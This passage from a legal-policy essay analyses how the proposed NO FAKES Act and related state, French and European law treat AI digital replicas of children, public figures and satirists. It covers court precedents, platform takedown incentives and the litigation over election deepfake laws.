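The NO FAKES Act would change this rule for digital replicas. Under the U.S. Senate's June 2026 text, a licence for a living minor's replica could last no more than five years and would end no later than the minor's 18th birthday. As with an adult's licence, the agreement would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses, but a court would also have to approve it under state law.

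The consent forms Teri Shields signed would fail these tests, because they described no particular use and no court had approved them. But Brooke Shields would still have lost her case, because the bill does not cover unaltered photographs.

The protection has other gaps. Only adults must sign their own licences. An "authorized representative" may sign for a child, who need not agree. The bill gives judges no criteria for approving a licence. It also leaves the procedure to the states, and a state with a procedure only for child actors might have none for a child whose parents want to license her face to a toy company. New York's procedure lets a judge revoke approval later, as *Shields v. Gross* records, but the federal bill does not guarantee this.

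The bill's exception for union agreements also covers children, so a union could agree to terms that let a company keep using a child actor's replica after the actor turned 18. Without a union agreement, the company would have to stop making new replicas at that point, but it might still be able to run a finished advert even if the actor objected to it.

### Children in family videos

Parents who film their children for a paying online audience usually need no licence. Some states have begun to regulate the earnings. Since July 2024, Illinois has required video-makers to set aside earnings for any child under 16 who appears in at least 30% of their content over a 30-day period. The child's share is at least half the percentage of content that shows them, so if a girl appears in 60% of the videos, at least 30% of the earnings from the videos that show her must go into a trust for her. California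 has a similar law.

These laws entitle children to pay but don't let them refuse to appear. Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, also bars children under 14 from this kind of work. Anyone 13 or older can demand that the video-maker delete content showing them as a child. Legislators wrote these laws with ordinary recordings in mind. A family that generated new episodes with an AI copy of a child might argue that the child had done no work, though the laws refer to a child's likeness.

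French law deals more directly with conflict inside the family. Under a 2024 law, parents must protect a child's image rights together and involve the child in decisions according to the child's age and maturity. If the parents disagree, a judge can forbid one parent from publishing pictures of the child without the other's permission. A judge can also give control of the child's image to someone else if publication seriously harms the child's dignity.

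### When parent and child disagree

Under the NO FAKES Act, the child owns the right, and a parent or guardian may also enforce it. Either could send a platform a takedown notice. The bill sets no minimum age and accepts an electronic signature, so a 15-year-old could have a fake removed without telling her parents.

American courts generally require an adult to represent a minor who sues, so a child whose parents refused would need a relative or a court-appointed guardian to act instead. A parent could also sue against the child's wishes. For example, a father might want to punish the boy who made a fake of his daughter, while she wants everyone to forget it. The bill does not specify whose wishes prevail, and either parent could sue without the other's agreement.

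A child's position is weakest when a parent made the content. Suppose a mother posts a realistic AI video of her seven-year-old son performing a comedy routine he never gave. Read literally, the bill would make her liable, because her son owns the right and she cannot license it without a court's approval, which she does not have. This reading would protect a child whose parents used his replica to earn money, but it would also cover a harmless birthday video, and a judge might look for a way to avoid it.

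In any case, the son's claim could expire before he is old enough to sue on his own, because the bill does not expressly pause its three-year deadline during childhood. If he understood at 12 what his mother had done, the deadline could pass when he was 15. The DEFIANCE Act avoids this problem for sexual fakes by starting its deadline no earlier than the victim's eighteenth birthday.

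## Public figures, parody and political speech

The right of publicity is worth most to famous people because their likenesses are the most valuable. But they also have the weakest claim to be left alone, and others have the greatest freedom to depict them. An advertiser might pay a film star millions to use her voice and would pay a schoolgirl nothing, yet the public has far more reason to discuss, imitate and mock the film star, and more reason still to mock a government minister.

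American courts give less protection to adverts and other speech that only proposes a sale, so a shop that cloned the minister's voice for a radio commercial would probably lose if sued. Films, songs, news reports and jokes have full First Amendment protection, even when sold for profit. The US Supreme Court has decided only one case on how that protection limits the right of publicity, and lower courts have since developed their own tests. The satirist in Case C has a strong case under some of these tests but a weak one under others.

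### Taking a whole act

The Supreme Court has decided one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), in which a human cannonball sued a television station for broadcasting his entire act and won five to four. The majority compared his right to a copyright, reasoning that he had put time and money into the act and would have less reason to do so if viewers could see all of it for free. The justices noted that he wanted to be paid for the broadcast, not to stop it. The station could have reported the facts about his act without owing him anything.

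Justice Powell warned in his dissent that a news editor who cannot tell how many seconds make up an "entire act" may decide not to show the footage at all, however newsworthy it is. Critics of the NO FAKES Act now make much the same argument about platforms.

The minister in Case C can't rely on *Zacchini*, because the satirist copied no performance and nobody would watch a fake announcement instead of paying to hear a real one. The case is more useful to a singer whose clone releases albums. Even there the fit is imperfect, because the station broadcast an act that Zacchini had performed, while the clone sings new songs.

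### Transformative use

California's Supreme Court devised a broader test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had sold prints and T-shirts bearing his charcoal drawing of the comedy trio the Three Stooges. The court borrowed from copyright law and considered whether he had transformed their likenesses. Under its test, artists can claim First Amendment protection if they use a celebrity's likeness as raw material for an original work, but not if the depiction of the celebrity is "the very sum and substance" of the work. Saderup lost because, although he drew skilfully, he had aimed at an accurate portrait and added little else. Two years later the same court protected a comic book whose artists had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains.

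The federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied the transformative use test to computer graphics in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013). Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers University quarterback, sued over a college football game in which the Rutgers quarterback had his height, weight, shirt number and home state, but not his name. The court let his claim proceed by two votes to one because the game showed him doing what he had actually done, playing college football, in a realistic stadium. Users' ability to change his appearance did not alter that conclusion. Judge Ambro, dissenting, would have considered the creative work in the game as a whole.

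The result in Case C depends on which of these judges a court follows. If the court looks only at the minister's face and voice, the satirist will probably lose, because the video depicts the minister accurately and in an ordinary official role. If it looks at the whole video, the satirist has a stronger defense, because the likeness is raw material for an invented speech with a political point. *Comedy III* supports this second approach. The court there wrote that an artist's contribution could range from "heavy-handed lampooning" to subtle social criticism, but the case did not involve an image that viewers might mistake for a recording.

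Realistic satire has difficulty passing the transformative test because the test favors changes to the likeness, and this kind of satire works by leaving the likeness unchanged. A cartoon of a minister as a pig passes easily, but a lifelike video making the same criticism may fail, since a more convincing imitation makes the satirist seem to have added less.

Realism can also matter because a lifelike fake is more likely to mislead viewers, and a lifelike double can take a performer's work. Neither problem has much to do with originality. A court worried about deception could ask how many viewers would believe the video, and a court worried about lost work could ask whether anybody would hire the double. Under the transformative test, judges approach both questions only indirectly, and in Case C the test could count against a video that fools nobody.

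### Films about real people

Film-makers have usually won lawsuits brought by the people they portray. In 2017 the FX network broadcast a drama about two contemporaries of Olivia de Havilland, a star of *Gone with the Wind*. De Havilland was portrayed in fewer than 17 of its 392 minutes, including in an interview that never took place. She had not consented, and she sued. A trial judge let the case proceed, but in *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018) a California appeals court threw it out, writing that a person portrayed in a drama, whether a legend or unknown, "does not own history". Her false light claim also failed, because she had to prove actual malice and could not.

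A federal appeals court went further in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016). Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, said that the makers of *The Hurt Locker* had based their hero on him. The court treated California's publicity law as a restriction on the content of speech. Such a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. The court held that California had no compelling interest in stopping the film.

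These decisions are the satirist's best precedents because they protect invented scenes as well as accurate ones and do not require the artist to alter anybody's face. The minister could reply that everyone watching FX knew they were seeing Zeta-Jones play de Havilland. No judge in these cases had to consider a computer-generated de Havilland that viewers might have taken for archive footage. The decisions establish that people may portray a public figure without consent, but leave open whether the portrayal may pass for a recording.

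Winning can also take so long that a satirist working alone would probably give up. Christopher Porco, a convicted murderer, sued over a television film about his crime and persuaded a New York judge to forbid the broadcast. An appeals court overturned that order, and the broadcaster won on First Amendment grounds after eight years of litigation.

### The European balance

In Europe, courts weigh the right to private life against freedom of expression, and neither automatically comes first. The leading case on pictures is *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012). A German magazine had published a photograph of Princess Caroline of Monaco on a skiing holiday, next to an article about the illness of her father, the reigning prince. The German courts allowed that picture because readers had a legitimate interest in the prince's health and in how his family behaved while he was ill. They banned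 two other holiday pictures that had no such connection. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision unanimously and listed what national courts should consider:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has dealt with the press in the past
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
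- the circumstances in which the photographer took the pictures

Most of this favours the satirist in Case C. Government policy is a matter of general interest, and the Strasbourg court has long held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people. The minister's best arguments concern the video's form and consequences, particularly if many viewers believed it. The last item on the list fits this case badly, because the judges had hidden and intrusive photographers in mind and nobody photographed the minister.

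A European judge can therefore consider both the politics and the deception, which a judge applying the transformative test can hardly do. But satirists cannot know beforehand how much weight a judge will give to the people who missed the joke, and the Strasbourg court needs strong reasons to overrule a national court that has considered the right factors. Denmark's proposed exception for satire would leave its citizens with similar uncertainty.

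### From merchandise to films

Sheffner (2026), in *From Merchandise to Movies*, argues that American courts had settled most of this by 2019 and that legislators have since unsettled it. He is a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association but wrote the article in his own name. He points out that for decades, states that passed publicity statutes also exempted "expressive works" such as films, books and songs. Film-makers could read the exemption and know that the statute did not apply to their films. Without one, they have to pay lawyers to argue a First Amendment defence.

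New York moved away from that position in two steps. Its 2020 law restricted digital replicas of dead performers who had lived in the state, but only in live musical performances and in scripted films and programmes where the replica played a fictional character. Heirs had a claim only if the public was likely to think that they had authorised the replica, and a producer could avoid liability with a prominent disclaimer. Sheffner considers that closer to a rule against consumer fraud than to intellectual property. In December 2025 New York dropped the deception requirement, which shifted the law's purpose from protecting audiences to giving heirs control over what film-makers may show. Heirs can now object to a replica in a new film even if every viewer knows that they refused permission. The change does not affect the minister, who is alive and not a performer.

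California, Illinois, Montana and Tennessee have also extended replica rights to films or songs, but their exceptions don't always help much. Tennessee's now apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, so a comedian there has to predict how a court would rule on the First Amendment to know whether the comedy exception applies. As Sheffner says, this defeats the purpose of having an exception.

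Sheffner is most critical of rights that last after death, because they affect anyone who wants to make a film about the past. CMG Worldwide, a company that manages dead people's rights, lists about 270 clients, including Albert Einstein and Rosa Parks. Sheffner accepts that a state may have a compelling interest in stopping replicas that take work from living performers. But dead performers have no work to lose, and American law has never let families sue for defamation of the dead.

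Preminger and Kugler draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that courts developed their generous protection for films when a depiction meant an actor in make-up or a clumsy character in a video game. A deepfake can replace the performer altogether and can also falsify a person's record of behaviour, for example by showing Taylor Swift selling rifles when she has spoken against automatic weapons. They would require explicit permission for many expressive deepfakes, and would not accept a vague clause in an old contract.

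Each side is more convincing about a different kind of case. Preminger and Kugler focus mainly on entertainment, where a double can take an actor's role. The minister has no acting career to protect, and defamation law already covers at least some lies about what a politician said. Sheffner describes the precedents accurately, but they concerned actors and other conventional portrayals, and his employer's members would benefit from fewer restrictions. When he wrote, he knew of no lawsuit under the new state replica provisions, so both sides are predicting how judges will rule.

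### What the NO FAKES Act would exclude

The NO FAKES Act would apply to films and online videos as well as adverts, but the amended text that the U.S. Senate printed in June 2026 lists five uses that would be exempt from liability.

| Excluded use | Main condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports reports | The report is genuine, and the replica is its subject or materially relevant to it | A news programme shows the Case C video in a report about it |
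| Documentary, historical or biographical works, including partly fictional ones | The person appears as themselves, and viewers do not get the false impression of an authentic recording | A drama invents a private conversation between two presidents |
| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | The use is "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" | The Case C video itself |
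| Fleeting or negligible uses | None | A famous face appears in a crowd for a second |
| Adverts for any of these works | The replica is relevant to the work | A trailer for the drama about the presidents |

Only the documentary exclusion expressly limits deception. The satirist can argue that Congress would have written the same limit for satire if it had wanted one. On that reading, the Case C video is lawful even if some people believe it. The minister would answer that a hoax is neither "bona fide" satire nor in the public interest. The bill defines neither phrase, so a judge could accept either argument.

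An AI label is no defence under the bill, but it could help a documentary-maker show that viewers did not mistake a scene for a real recording, or help a satirist show that a joke was meant as a joke.

Musical recordings on a soundtrack get less protection. A documentary would lose the documentary exclusion if it used a singer's cloned voice in a song on its soundtrack, unless the First Amendment protected the use anyway. That wording creates the problem Sheffner identified in Tennessee's law.

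### Would platforms remove lawful satire?

Most disputes would never reach a judge who could apply these exclusions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, signed a coalition letter asking the Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill as drafted. In *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News*, EFF warns of a "heckler's veto", in which people who dislike lawful speech could get it taken down by complaining. It argues that platforms would remove material before assessing it, because the bill does not protect a company that honestly misjudges whether something is satire.

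That last point is right, since the bill's reduced damages for reasonable mistakes do not cover mistakes about satire. The warning about penalties of up to $750,000 per work is less accurate, because a platform with a working complaints system would normally owe $25,000. But a claimant could argue that a company that ignored a valid notice did not make the good-faith effort needed to avoid the higher sum, since removal is one of its obligations.

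The smaller sum is enough to discourage a platform from defending its users. Suppose its lawyers are 95% sure that the Case C video is lawful satire. Leaving the video up has an expected cost of 5% × $25,000, or $1,250, before legal fees. Even at 99% certainty the expected cost is $250, while the clip may earn the platform a few dollars in advertising. Taking it down costs almost nothing, because the bill gives the satirist no claim against the platform. Companies seem to behave this way, since X removed every picture named in Li and colleagues' bogus copyright complaints.

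Other objections to the bill are weaker. It covers only realistic replicas of a particular person, so a singer who merely sounds influenced by Dolly Parton would not violate it. EFF's *Tell Congress* describes the bill too broadly, as a property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style".

The bill's sponsors reply that they have dealt with the risk. A statement from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, presents the new counter-notice as a way to protect free speech. Blackburn also told senators that the bill had "excluded commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody content from being removed" (The Washington Times, 2026). She is wrong about the procedure. The exclusions protect a satirist from liability, but a platform that receives a notice may still remove the satire, and has good reason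 to.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, calls the counter-notice "unworkable" in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). That is too strong for a film studio with a legal department, but fair for most people who post jokes. The satirist needs a notary and has to wait at least 14 days. A minister who complains ten days before an election can therefore keep the video offline until after the vote, even if the satirist sends a valid counter-notice immediately. The penalty for false notices would not deter a minister who had honestly considered whether the video was satire and reached the wrong answer.

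The bill's subpoena procedure also threatens anonymous satirists. The court clerk must issue the subpoena if the paperwork is in order, and no judge first considers whether the claim has merit. The minister would have to swear to use the satirist's name only to protect rights under the Act, but could still learn that a particular civil servant runs an anonymous account mocking the minister.

These objections remain even though YouTube and TikTok support the bill, because a platform can protect itself by deleting its users' work. Congress could address the main objection by extending the reduced damages to platforms that reasonably believe a video is satire or news. It could also require platforms to restore a video within a day or two of a counter-notice, at least for non-sexual videos of public officials. These changes would not reduce protection for victims of sexual fakes, since the exclusions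 do not apply to sexually explicit material.

### Doubts in the Senate

Some senators who voted for the bill in committee still had reservations. The Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt supported sending it to the floor but raised free-speech concerns. According to Roll Call, Lee said that the draft raised "some potentially significant concerns" and that Congress should not accidentally chill speech while protecting creators. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, thought the new version was much better on free expression but still wanted changes to the duties it placed on platforms, music services and video-game developers.

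These doubts led Cruz to object on the Senate floor in September, when he raised The Onion and President Trump's AI videos. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. But the bill's text would also cover replicas that defraud nobody. Cruz offered to keep working with her, but told her "at least as of now, I object", Raw Story reports.

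Cruz also cited his own law, the Take It Down Act, as the only major AI bill this Congress had passed. His position is not entirely consistent, since that law has no counter-notice procedure. But mistakenly removing an intimate image is much less likely to affect a political argument.

### Election deepfake laws in court

Legislators have already tried to protect politicians from synthetic likenesses, and the results are the closest thing to a test of how judges would treat Case C under a wider law. By the end of 2024, twenty states had laws on election deepfakes, according to figures Sheffner cites.

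In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a parody of a campaign advert for Kamala Harris. It used an AI imitation of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. One banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election if it was likely to harm their reputation or chances. Anyone who received the content could sue, not just the candidate. Satire was lawful only with a label at least as large as the biggest text on the screen, and Kohls said such a label would leave no room for his video.

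Judge John Mendez blocked most of that law in October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and struck it down in August 2025. Applying strict scrutiny, he accepted that deepfakes could endanger elections but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that it punished speech that was only likely to do harm. Other people could answer a misleading video with the truth, and candidates could already sue for defamation or under privacy law. He also found that the compulsory label ruined satirists' jokes. Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the other California law, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, and did not decide whether that law violated the First Amendment.

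Minnesota made it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent before an election, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged that law too, but in January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it. She held that he was not at risk of prosecution, because the law covered only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and he labelled his videos as parody. Elon Musk's X Corp. sued over the law that April. It argues that the threat of criminal liability would make platforms delete any post that might be illegal, and that the First Amendment and Section 230 forbid the law. The outcome of X Corp.'s suit is unconfirmed.

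These cases are only a rough guide to how courts would treat a general likeness right. The ruling against California's platform law matters little here, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute and the NO FAKES Act contains one. The ruling on the ban is more relevant, because a court that followed *Sarver* would also apply strict scrutiny to the NO FAKES Act, at least for films and political videos. The minister would then struggle to name a compelling interest that defamation law does not already serve. In the Minnesota case, Kohls was safe because he labelled his work, but a label is no defence under the NO FAKES Act.

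The federal bill is better drafted than California's ban in some respects. Only the person depicted and those connected with them could sue, and satirists would not have to label anything. The bill also has a stronger justification where a replica takes a performer's work or shows someone in a sexual act. A judge is therefore more likely to forbid its use against particular speakers than to strike it down entirely, and the bill provides that the rest would survive such a ruling. The actor in Case B and the victim in Case A could keep their claims while the minister lost. But the satirist would benefit only after somebody had gone to court, and until then a minister could keep sending notices.
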